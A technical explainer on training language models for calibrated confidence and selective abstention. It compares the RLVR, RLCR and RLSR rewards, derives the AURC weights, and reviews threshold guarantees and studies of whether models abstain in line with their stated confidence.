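The most confident 10% of the RLCR model's answers were right about as often as random guesses among four options. That group contains only about 45 questions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but accuracy rose steadily as less confident answers were included. An RLCR model that Luo and colleagues trained on mathematics did better on the same questions, with 48.9% right in the top 10% and an AURC of 0.57, though this was still slightly worse than the base model's AURC of 0.55.

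Luo and colleagues also compared average confidence on HotpotQA questions that all their trained models got right with confidence on questions that all of them got wrong. The averages were 1.00 and 0.98 after RLVR, and 0.45 and 0.39 after RLCR. RLCR lowered confidence by more than half, but increased the difference between right and wrong answers only from 0.02 to 0.06.

Damani and colleagues' RLCR model separated correct from incorrect answers much better when paragraphs were missing, so the weak separation here may come from the training run rather than the reward.

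## What happens when the risk-coverage curve itself is the training reward?

A model can get much of the RLCR reward just by lowering its confidence, without ranking its answers any better. Luo and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning for selection reward (RLSR), which rewards each rollout based on whether it is right and where its confidence ranks among other rollouts. On average, RLSR gave better risk-coverage curves than RLVR and RLCR. But its reward is a less direct version of AURC than it first appears, and some of the models it outperformed seem to have been weaker than the published originals.

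### From the curve to a weight for each error

AURC averages the error rate among the most confident answer, the top two, the top three and so on. An error in position $j$ from the top counts in the error rate of every larger set, and contributes $1/k$ to the error rate of the top $k$. Its total weight is therefore

$$w_j = \sum_{k=j}^{N} \frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\, e_{(j)}.$$

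Zhou and colleagues derived this form, and RLSR builds on it. For the earlier example of five answers, the weights and the resulting RLSR rewards are:

| Position by confidence | Answer | Weight | RLSR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 2.283 | +2.283 |
| 2 | right | 1.283 | +1.283 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.783 | −0.783 |
| 4 | right | 0.45 | +0.45 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The weights of the two errors add up to 0.983, and dividing by five gives the familiar AURC of 0.197.

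The weights add up to $N$ however the answers are ordered, so the average weight is 1. In a large set, the most confident tenth of the answers carries about a third of the total weight, and the least confident half carries about 15%.

### Why right answers get a reward too

The obvious reward is the negative of AURC, which penalizes each wrong answer by its weight and gives right answers 0. Luo and colleagues point out that a confident right answer would then get the same reward as a lucky guess with low confidence, so nothing would push the confidence of right answers above that of wrong ones. The penalty for a wrong answer is also smallest at the bottom of the confidence ranking, and a right answer gets 0 at any rank, so each answer does best with the lowest possible confidence.

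Their solution, which they call lifted AURC, replaces the error indicator of 1 or 0 with +1 for an error and −1 for a right answer:

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{lift}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\,(2e_{(j)} - 1) = 2\,\mathrm{AURC} - 1.$$

Each answer's reward is the negative of its term, so the reward is the answer's weight if the answer is right and minus that weight if it is wrong. The average reward over the five answers is 0.607, which equals $1 - 2 \times 0.197$. Maximising this average over a whole set of answers is the same as minimising AURC.

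Luo and colleagues compared the plain and lifted versions by training Qwen2.5-7B on 6,000 HotpotQA questions with each. The lifted version produced a wider gap between the model's confidence in right and wrong answers, both on the training questions and on 500 new ones.

### Ranking 1,536 answers at once

An answer's weight depends on its rank among all the answers, but training handles only a few questions at a time. RLSR therefore ranks answers within each batch. The model writes 32 rollouts for each of 48 questions. A checker grades the 1,536 answers, and RLSR sorts them by confidence and assigns the weights. The top weight is about 7.91, the middle one 0.69 and the lowest 0.0007. Rollouts with the same confidence each get the average of their weights.

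The ranking covers all 48 questions because selective prediction compares answers to different questions. GRPO then compares each reward with the average reward for the same question. Luo and colleagues left out the usual division by the standard deviation. With the division, AURC on HotpotQA was 0.46 instead of 0.44.

A small batch with three rollouts for each of two questions shows how the two steps fit together:

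| Question | Answer | Confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | right | 0.95 | +2.45 | +1.52 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.90 | −1.45 | −0.79 |
| Easy | right | 0.80 | +0.95 | +0.02 |
| Easy | wrong | 0.60 | −0.62 | −1.54 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.50 | −0.37 | +0.29 |
| Hard | wrong | 0.30 | −0.17 | +0.49 |

Under RLSR, as under RLCR, the model learns to be less confident on the hard question, even though all three answers are wrong. The right answer with confidence 0.80 gets almost no advantage because the other right answer ranks higher.

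Sorting 1,536 numbers takes negligible time. Training on HotpotQA took about 62 hours on four H100 GPUs with each of the three methods.

### How directly does the reward target AURC?

Luo and colleagues do not work out what this reward encourages a single rollout to do, but it follows from their formula. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and keep the confidence of every other rollout fixed. If the answer's rank gives it weight $w$, its expected reward before GRPO subtracts the average is

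$$p\,w - (1-p)\,w = (2p-1)\,w.$$

If $p$ is above 0.5, the expected reward rises with the weight, so the best confidence is the highest available, while for $p$ below 0.5 it is the lowest. An answer with a 55% chance of being right therefore has the same best confidence as one with a 99% chance. Under RLCR, their best confidences would be 0.55 and 0.99.

AURC itself does not favour this. Suppose an answer with a 60% chance of being right ranks second out of five, below one with a 90% chance. Moving it to the top raises its weight from 1.283 to 2.283 and its expected reward by 0.2. But the better answer drops to second and its expected reward falls by 0.8, so the total falls by 0.6 and the expected AURC worsens by 0.06.

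More generally, suppose answer $i$ overtakes answer $j$ directly above it, and the two weights differ by $d$. The expected rewards change as follows:

$$\text{answer } i \text{ alone: } (2p_i - 1)\,d, \qquad \text{whole batch: } 2\,(p_i - p_j)\,d.$$

When one answer overtakes another in the confidence ranking, AURC improves if the answer that moved up is more likely to be right than the one it overtook. The RLSR reward for the answer that moved up improves if that answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The gradient of AURC includes the effect on the overtaken answer, but RLSR omits this effect because it credits each rollout only with its own reward.

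The threshold of 0.5 comes from the choice of +1 and −1. If a right answer instead earned $(1-t)\,w$ and a wrong one lost $t\,w$, a single rollout would gain from a higher rank only if $p$ exceeded $t$. The best ranking for the whole batch would be the same for every $t$, because the weights always add up to $N$. Plain AURC corresponds to $t = 1$, where no uncertain answer gains from a higher rank. A developer who needs 90% accuracy could try $t = 0.9$, which Luo and colleagues did not test.

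If training followed this incentive fully, the model would use only two levels of confidence. Suppose its accuracy is 90% on half of the questions and 60% on the other half. It would give every answer a confidence of 1, and the expected AURC would be 0.25, the same as the error rate. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, the optimum under RLCR, the expected AURC would be 0.15. So with perfect training, RLCR would achieve a better AURC than RLSR.

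Real training stops well before this point. The incentive is proportional to the distance between $p$ and 0.5, so it is almost ten times stronger for an answer with a 99% chance of being right than for one with a 55% chance. A model that stops partway can therefore rank its answers well. On a set of medical exam questions, for example, the RLSR model gave a confidence of 1 to only 3% of its answers, although more than half of all its answers were right.

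By the same formula, raising the probability $p$ of a correct answer by ten percentage points adds $0.2w$ to the expected reward, which is about 1.58 at the top of a batch of 1,536 but almost nothing at the bottom. Under RLVR, the same improvement adds 0.1 at every position. Once the model has learned to give low confidence on hard questions, it has little incentive to get better at them. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that RLSR's error rate at full coverage was similar to or slightly higher than that of the other methods.

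*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* also notes that the AURC reward is not a proper scoring rule, so it does not necessarily encourage calibration.

### Results

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA or on mathematics with each of the three rewards. They tested the HotpotQA models on the original HotpotQA and on the modified version with missing paragraphs, and averaged the two results. Each cell gives AURC, then ECE:

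| Training and test questions | Untrained | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same subject | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.05 | 0.44 / 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, six unfamiliar sets | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.46 / 0.23 | 0.41 / 0.28 |
| Mathematics, same subject | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.24 / 0.18 |
| Mathematics, five unfamiliar sets | 0.49 / 0.44 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.34 |

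RLSR had the best AURC in all four comparisons, and RLCR had the best ECE. On HotpotQA, the RLSR model got 66.0% of its most confident tenth of answers right, compared with 53.5% for RLCR and 45.5% for RLVR. On mathematics, the figures were closer, at 78.8%, 76.7% and 72.2%.

Better ranking explains at least part of the improvement. The RLSR model's average confidence was 0.89 on HotpotQA questions that all three models got right and 0.52 on questions that all three got wrong. That gap of 0.37 was much larger than RLCR's 0.06 and RLVR's 0.02. Differences in accuracy cannot explain the larger gap, because all three models had the same accuracy on these questions.

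The averages combine test sets with very different results. On the modified HotpotQA, AURC was 0.44 for RLSR and 0.55 for RLCR, but on the original version it was 0.44 and 0.46. RLSR's advantage therefore came mainly from questions with missing paragraphs. In mathematics, it came from new problems in the training collection, where RLSR had an AURC of 0.24 and RLCR 0.32. On MATH-500, RLSR was slightly worse, at 0.36 against RLCR's 0.33.

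Further tests all favoured RLSR, but often by less:

| Test | RLVR | RLCR | RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, five random seeds | 0.537 | 0.509 | 0.478 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, six unfamiliar sets | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Programming, after HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Programming, after mathematics | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The main results always use the model's most likely next token. The test with five seeds instead sampled tokens at random, favoring likely ones, and RLSR's lead over RLCR on HotpotQA fell from 0.07 to 0.03. The standard deviations were between 0.006 and 0.012, so the remaining lead is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling the answers. However, the seeds seem to vary only the answers and not the training, so the test doesn't measure how much retraining the models would change the results.

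The size of RLSR's lead over RLCR also depends on the judge. On four of the unfamiliar sets, a language model decides whether each answer matches the known one. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, RLSR's AURC was 0.04 lower than RLCR's. The difference was 0.02 with Qwen2.5-32B and 0.01 with gpt-oss-20b. RLSR's lead was also smaller when self-consistency or log-probabilities replaced the written confidence.

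### Batch size

RLSR estimates each answer's rank from a single batch, so a smaller batch should make the reward noisier. Luo and colleagues varied the number of questions in a batch and the number of rollouts for each question. The last three columns give AURC after training on HotpotQA:

| Questions | Rollouts per question | Answers ranked together | HotpotQA | Unfamiliar mathematics | Other unfamiliar sets |
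|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 32 | 1,536 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 32 | 512 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 48 | 16 | 768 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 32 | 16 | 512 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Batch size made little difference on HotpotQA and the non-mathematical sets. Halving the rollouts per question halved the compute needed to generate them, and AURC on HotpotQA rose only from 0.44 to 0.46.

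Results on unfamiliar mathematics were much more sensitive. AURC rose from 0.30 to 0.49 when the batch had 32 questions instead of 48, while RLCR and RLVR scored 0.37 and 0.38 with the larger batch. Noise in the ranking is not a good explanation, because a batch of 768 answers did much better than one of 1,024. Luo and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of its mathematics. Smaller batches mean more updates for the same number of questions, and their training did not penalise drift from the original model. But the two runs with 32 questions per batch had the same number of updates and still differed, with AURCs of 0.49 and 0.39.

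Some of this may be chance variation between training runs. The experiment did not test RLVR and RLCR with smaller batches, so they might be just as sensitive. Until someone repeats the training, RLSR's advantage on unfamiliar questions is less certain than its advantage on HotpotQA.

### Were the other models trained well enough?

Luo and colleagues trained their own RLVR and RLCR models for this comparison, and these appear less accurate on HotpotQA than those of Damani and colleagues. The new RLVR model was almost always nearly certain of its answers, so its ECE is close to its error rate. Its ECE was 0.51 on the original HotpotQA and 0.62 on the modified version, which implies that it got about 49% and 38% right. Damani and colleagues' RLVR model got 63.0% and 46.0% right.

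Differences in evaluation probably do not explain this. Both groups used 1,000 questions from the original HotpotQA and 500 from the modified version, required an exact match with the known answer, and always took the most likely next token. The untrained model also performed about equally well, with Damani and colleagues measuring 39.7% accuracy on the original version and Luo and colleagues finding 40.8% among the more confident half of its answers.

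The training did differ. Luo and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices that adjust them. Their matrices had rank 1, the smallest possible, and they used a learning rate of 0.00001 with 1,536 rollouts per batch. Damani and colleagues do not mention LoRA, and used a learning rate of 0.000001 with 2,048 rollouts per batch. They also trained their RLVR model to write only its reasoning and answer, while the newer version also had to write an analysis and a confidence.

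Higher accuracy alone can outweigh RLSR's better ranking. On the original HotpotQA, the older RLVR model has an AUROC of 0.50, so its confidence carries no information about which answers are correct. But its error rate is 37%, which gives it an expected AURC of about 0.37, better than the RLSR model's 0.44. On the modified version, the RLVR model's expected AURC is about 0.54, worse than RLSR's 0.44.

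The older RLCR model is a stronger competitor. It got 62.1% right on the original version, with an AUROC of 0.69, and 44.4% on the modified version, with an AUROC of 0.80. Damani and colleagues did not report AURC, but assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width gives roughly 0.24 and 0.32. These estimates are crude, but both are well below RLSR's 0.44.

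On mathematics, the new RLVR model seems to match the old one, with an ECE of 0.25 compared with 0.26. That makes the comparison fairer, but RLSR led RLCR by only 0.02.

All three methods used the same rank-1 adapters and training settings, so the experiments are good evidence that RLSR ranks answers better than RLCR under those conditions. They don't show that RLSR would beat RLCR with the original training settings, or in models larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones tested.

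### Other ways to train for selection

Others had already built selection into fine-tuning before Luo and colleagues, who describe their work as the first to align pretrained language models with selective prediction. *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduced ASPIRE, which trains a small number of parameters to adapt a model to a task and help it evaluate its own answers. *SelectLLM* (Mao, Durand and colleagues, 2026) makes selection part of the fine-tuning objective and optimises performance on the questions the model covers. This is closer to lowering the selective risk at a chosen coverage than to lowering AURC. On factual, everyday and medical questions, SelectLLM abstained more appropriately than standard methods while staying accurate.

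Another approach compares right and wrong answers in pairs. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) argues that GRPO's usual advantages, which depend only on rewards, do not lead to a good ranking. It adds the model's uncertainty to the advantage through a smooth surrogate for AUROC. Comparing answers with each other is closer to what the AURC gradient requires than comparing them with a fixed threshold.

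Reinforcement learning with confidence margin, or RLCM, applies the idea of separation within a single solution. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, interrupt the model's reasoning at several points and make it answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of correct answers shows how promising the reasoning was so far. A probe reads the model's activations at the same points and estimates this share. The margin reward is the probe's average confidence at points where at least half of the answers were right, minus its average at the other points:

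$$R_{\text{margin}} = \overline{C}_{\text{promising}} - \overline{C}_{\text{unpromising}}.$$

If the probe's confidence averages 0.7 at the promising points and 0.4 at the others, the margin is 0.3. The experiments comparing rewards gave the margin a weight of 0.1, so it adds 0.03 to a reward of 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one. The probe is trained separately, so the model can't raise the margin by writing a higher confidence score. It has to reason in a way that makes promising and unpromising points easier for the probe to tell apart.

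If every point in a solution is promising, the second average counts as 0 and the reward is the probe's confidence. If no point is promising, the reward is minus that confidence. RLCM therefore also favours high confidence on easy questions and low confidence on hard ones, with the dividing line at a success rate of one half, as in RLSR.

The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. These are the averages over five sets of mathematics problems:

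| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | Probe | 62.1% | 0.130 |
| RLCR | Written | 61.0% | 0.189 |
| RLCM | Probe | 61.8% | 0.091 |

RLCM differs from RLCR in both its reward and its confidence score, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Another experiment used the same kind of probe for every reward. On AIME 2025, a Brier penalty on the final answer gave an ECE of 0.317, a Brier penalty at intermediate points gave 0.171, and RLCM's margin gave 0.123. On AIME 2024, the ECEs were 0.224, 0.064 and 0.061. Most of the improvement therefore came from checking confidence during the reasoning, and a smaller part came from rewarding separation.

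RLCM's confidence was also more useful for choosing among several solutions to the same problem. Weighting each solution's vote by its confidence raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8% after RLCM and from 71.9% to 72.3% after ordinary GRPO, but lowered it from 68.3% to 67.5% after RLCR. Wang and colleagues did not report AURC, so it is unclear how well RLCM would rank answers to different questions.

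## Does a calibrated model abstain when it should?

The order of the confidence scores determines the risk-coverage curve, and setting a threshold selects a point on it. Calibration can help in choosing that threshold. A separate program that filters finished answers applies the threshold exactly, but a language model that decides for itself whether to answer may follow its own confidence only loosely.

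### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected cost of $1-p$, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

$$1 - p < d, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > 1 - d.$$

If an error harms a clinic as much as losing 200 minutes of work and a review takes 10 minutes, then $d = 10/200 = 0.05$, and the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 95%. Chow's rejection rule and the benchmark rule of Kalai and colleagues both take this form. In the benchmark rule, the credit for abstaining equals $1-d$.

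With calibrated scores, the clinic can work out the threshold from its costs alone. If reviews become more expensive at night, it can lower the threshold without testing the model again.

With the same threshold, overconfidence can make the system answer when it should abstain, and underconfidence can make it abstain when it should answer. Suppose the loss from abstaining, $d$, is 0.2, so the threshold is 0.8. If an overconfident model gives 0.9 confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time, the system releases them at an expected loss of 0.3 each, although the loss from abstaining is 0.2. If an underconfident model gives 0.7 confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, the system withholds them at a loss of 0.2 each, although the expected loss from answering is 0.1.

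A set of questions with known answers can replace calibration. In the earlier example, a model gets 90% of group A and 50% of group B right. With $d = 0.2$, the average cost per question is:

| Confidence in A and B | Threshold | Answers released | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.8, from costs | none | 0.20 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.8, from costs | all | 0.30 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.985, from labelled questions | group A | 0.15 |
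| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.8, from costs | group A | 0.15 |

The overconfident scores do worst with the threshold derived from costs and as well as the best scores with a threshold chosen by testing.

A target for overall accuracy is looser than the cost rule, which applies to each answer separately. Suppose a calibrated model's confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If it releases every answer, its overall accuracy is 75%. If each answer must have a confidence of at least 0.75, it releases only half of them, and 87.5% of those are correct.

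### Calibration among the released answers

Thresholding a calibrated score keeps the released answers calibrated, because the system either releases or withholds all answers with the same confidence. Filtering by something else, such as topic, can make them miscalibrated. For example, if every answer has a confidence of 0.7 and the clinic's topic filter sends all of group B to its staff, the system releases group A's answers with a confidence of 0.7, although 90% of them are right.

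Fisch and colleagues define selective calibration as calibration among the released predictions:

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid s = t,\ \text{released}) = t.$$

"Calibrated Selective Classification" trains a separate network to select predictions whose confidence is reliable, while keeping coverage, the share of inputs that get a prediction, above a minimum set by the user. For example, a patient may have a 30% risk of lung cancer. The prediction "no cancer" will probably be right, but the 30% could change the patient's care, so it needs to be reliable. On image classification and cancer-risk tasks, the method reduced calibration error, summarised over coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with simpler selection methods. It suits a doctor who will act on the probability, but someone who needs few wrong answers still has to filter by confidence.

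### A medical test with a 75% target

Luo and colleagues tested whether a confidence threshold chosen on one set of medical questions works on another. They used Qwen2.5-7B models they had trained on HotpotQA with RLVR, RLCR and RLSR, which rewards confidence ranks. The questions came from MedQA, a collection of four-option questions from medical licensing exams. When they answered every question, all three models got between 57% and 59% right. For each model, the researchers found the lowest threshold at which it got at least 75% of its answers right on 1,272 validation questions, then applied that threshold to 1,273 test questions.

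| Training | Threshold | Accuracy, validation | Accuracy, test | Coverage, validation | Coverage, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | none met the target | 66.6% at a threshold of 1 | – | – | – |
| RLCR | 0.95 | 81.0% | 72.2% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| RLSR | 1.0 | 78.9% | 78.9% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

Even when the RLVR model stated a confidence of 1, it was right only two thirds of the time. Luo and colleagues tried to correct its confidence with temperature scaling, which for a single written number $s$ becomes

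$$s_T = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/T}}.$$

The best-fitting temperature was $T \approx 47.9$, an extreme correction that lowers a score of 0.999 to 0.54 and caps every score at 0.62. It doesn't change the order of the answers, so the model still can't reach 75% accuracy at any coverage.

The correction does, however, change what the system does under the cost rule. With $d = 0.25$ and the original scores, the system would release every answer with a stated confidence above 0.75. After scaling, no score reaches 0.75, so the system abstains on everything. Abstaining is the better decision here because the model's most confident answers are right only 66.6% of the time.

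RLCR's calibration did not carry over to medicine well enough to set a threshold without labelled questions. The selection rule is to use the lowest threshold that works on the validation set. That threshold was 0.95, so 0.75 must have failed.

The test accuracies are based on very few answers. RLCR released 18 and got 13 right, while RLSR released 38 and got 30 right. The exact 95% confidence intervals are 47% to 90% for RLCR and 63% to 90% for RLSR. Both contain the 75% target, and RLCR's accuracy would have been 77.8% if one more of its 18 answers had been right, so the test can't show that RLSR met the target and RLCR missed it. RLSR's higher coverage is better supported, since it released about twice as many answers.

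RLSR's threshold is also at the top of the scale, so a user who wanted 85% accuracy could not set a stricter one. Luo and colleagues' curve for RLSR falls to a very low risk at smaller coverages, but the answers in that part of the curve all have a confidence of 1, so its shape depends on how the program orders ties.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A threshold that just meets the target on the validation questions may have done so by luck. A safer method compares the target with an upper limit on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If $k$ of the $n$ released validation answers are wrong, the Clopper-Pearson limit $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$:

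$$\Pr\bigl(\mathrm{Binomial}(n, U) \le k\bigr) = \delta.$$

For a threshold fixed in advance, the true error rate is at most $U$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose $U$ is within the target. Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by chance, so a strict guarantee must also correct for the search, for instance by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds.

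On MedQA, the validation results correspond to 4 errors in 21 answers for RLCR and 8 in 38 for RLSR. With $\delta = 0.05$, the upper limits on the error rate are 38% and 35%, far above the permitted 25%. To pass, RLSR could have made at most 4 errors in its 38 answers. At its observed accuracy, it would need about 350 released answers, which at 3% coverage means nearly 12,000 validation questions.

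Certifying a low error rate takes many labelled answers, even when the model makes no errors. With no errors in $n$ answers, the upper bound on the error rate is $1 - \delta^{1/n}$. At $\delta = 0.05$, certifying an error rate of at most 25% takes 11 answers, 5% takes 59 and 1% takes 299.

Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee. It usually returns a set of candidate answers and uses labelled questions to make the set large enough to contain a right answer with a chosen probability, but the set typically contains wrong answers too. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps a single answer per question and uses confidence limits such as Clopper-Pearson to decide whether to release it.

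None of these guarantees requires calibrated confidence, although a poor confidence score leads to low coverage or no usable threshold. The guarantees also require exchangeability, which means roughly that the labelled and future questions come from the same source and their order carries no information.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) broke that assumption by choosing one threshold for all questions and then moderately changing the mix of question groups. The error rate exceeded its budget in up to 47% of trials. Even without such a change, a guarantee on the average error rate can hide a high error rate on difficult questions.

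The proposed solution sets separate thresholds for groups defined by subject and difficulty, with a correction for the number of groups. On ARC-Challenge, it eliminated the violations in 500 trials for two of the three models tested, but reduced the share of questions answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On the harder MMLU-Pro, one of those two models abstained on every question, and the other still slightly exceeded the budget in some groups.

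### Do models act on their own confidence?

When a model decides for itself whether to abstain, its confidence can help only by influencing that decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied this influence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, with four answer options added to each.

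In the first phase, the model had to choose one of four answers. The researchers recorded the probability it gave its choice and corrected that probability with temperature scaling. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to state its confidence on a ten-step scale. In the second phase, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but accuracy on the rest rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If its preferred answers stayed the same, about 60% of those it withheld would have been right. Its token probabilities ranked answers with an AUROC of 0.75 in the paper's comparison of confidence measures. Assuming that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, filtering by those probabilities at the same coverage would have given an accuracy of roughly 82%. (The paper's main text gives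 a higher AUROC of 0.90, which would make the shortfall larger.)

GPT-4o abstained more often when it was less confident. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 77%. The standardised effect of confidence was about ten times that of question difficulty, question wording or the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia. But confidence alone predicted whether the model abstained only modestly, with a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.11, where 0 means no improvement over a constant guess and 1 means perfect prediction.

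#### Changing confidence inside the model

The third phase tested whether confidence causally affects abstention in Gemma. Kumaran and colleagues averaged the model's activations over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence questions, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the activations, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without the intervention, 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

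A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to probability shifting from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence translated into a decision.

The size of the swing is strong evidence that these activations affect abstention, but they may represent more than confidence. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added could partly represent willingness to answer. The main pathway in their analysis also includes the probability of abstaining, which is close to the outcome the pathway is meant to explain.

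#### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase, the instructions told the model to answer only if its confidence exceeded a threshold between 0% and 100%. Higher thresholds produced more abstentions, and in GPT-4o the stated threshold and the model's confidence had about equally strong effects. Ignoring a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which GPT-4o abstained half the time was

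$$T_{50} \approx 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6,$$

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have $T_{50}$ equal to its confidence. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o's $T_{50}$ was 46%, so it often abstained when the instruction permitted an answer. Qwen was closer, at 67%. Gemma hardly abstained at all until the researchers reworded the prompt.

The researchers had to rescale these confidences to calibrate them, and they did not give the model the rescaled values. A developer can therefore have well-calibrated scores for a model whose own decisions about when to abstain follow a different threshold.

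#### The role of verbal confidence

Verbal confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. It still helped to predict whether the model would abstain, even after accounting for token probabilities. The last three columns give the pseudo-$R^2$ for predicting abstention in the second phase, with controls for difficulty, wording and available text:

| Model | AUROC, verbal | AUROC, token probability | Abstention from verbal | Abstention from token probability | Abstention from both |
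|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the two scores each capture part of a richer internal signal, with one closer to choosing the answer and the other to evaluating it. Gemma's activations just before the answer support this, because they contained nearly everything that either score could predict about the other. The activations also predicted abstention beyond what both scores could, with an AUROC of 0.77. The researchers don't know what this extra information is, but it does not appear to be hidden knowledge of the right answer. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59, and what it added to the two scores did not predict abstention.

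In selective prediction, a model's decision to abstain can depend on a signal that barely separates right answers from wrong ones, even when its token probabilities provide a better signal. The experiment used older models and did not let them reason in writing, so newer reasoning models may behave differently. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in the second phase.

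### Telling a model when an answer is warranted

Instructions can do more than state a confidence threshold. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that requires the model to state its confidence, lists a payoff for each outcome, and includes five principles calling for truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity. The payoffs appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

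If a right answer earns $\alpha$, a wrong one loses $\beta$ and an abstention earns $\gamma$, answering pays when

$$p > \frac{\beta + \gamma}{\alpha + \beta}.$$

The main experiments used payoffs of 1, 1 and 0.4, which give a threshold of 0.7. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess, so that they could check whether it had withheld the right questions. They compared the prompt with a filter on verbal confidence at the same coverage, using PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. The last column follows from the coverage and error rate:

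| Model | Coverage | Errors among answers, I-CALM | Errors among answers, filter | Average payoff, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 0.21 |

GPT-5 mini withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right. The difference between these two shares measures how well a model targets its abstentions. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improved this difference by an average of 28.7% over the filter, but most of that average comes from a 78% improvement for Llama, and the filter did better for GPT-5 mini.

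All three models still answered too often for the payoffs they were given. Abstaining on every question would have scored 0.4, more than any of them achieved.

The size of the payoffs had surprisingly little effect. In a version without the five principles, 41.8% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong. With the penalty for an error raised from 1 to 100, the model should have answered only when it was more than 99.4% confident, but 42.5% of its answers were still wrong. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 cut that share to 28.5%. At that reward the model should always abstain, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it knew. Prompts like this can make a model more cautious, but they do not make it calculate and apply a threshold.

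Each of the three elements contributed. Without the request for confidence, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 56% to 25%, and it was worse at choosing which questions to skip. Without the payoffs, its coverage rose to 76% and the error rate among its answers rose to 43%. Only allowing the models to say "I don't know" had unpredictable effects, with GPT-5 mini answering 29% of the questions and Llama answering 0.2%.

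### How often do current frontier models abstain?

AA-Omniscience is a test of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. An abstention counts as 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 when the test appeared in November 2025, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones.

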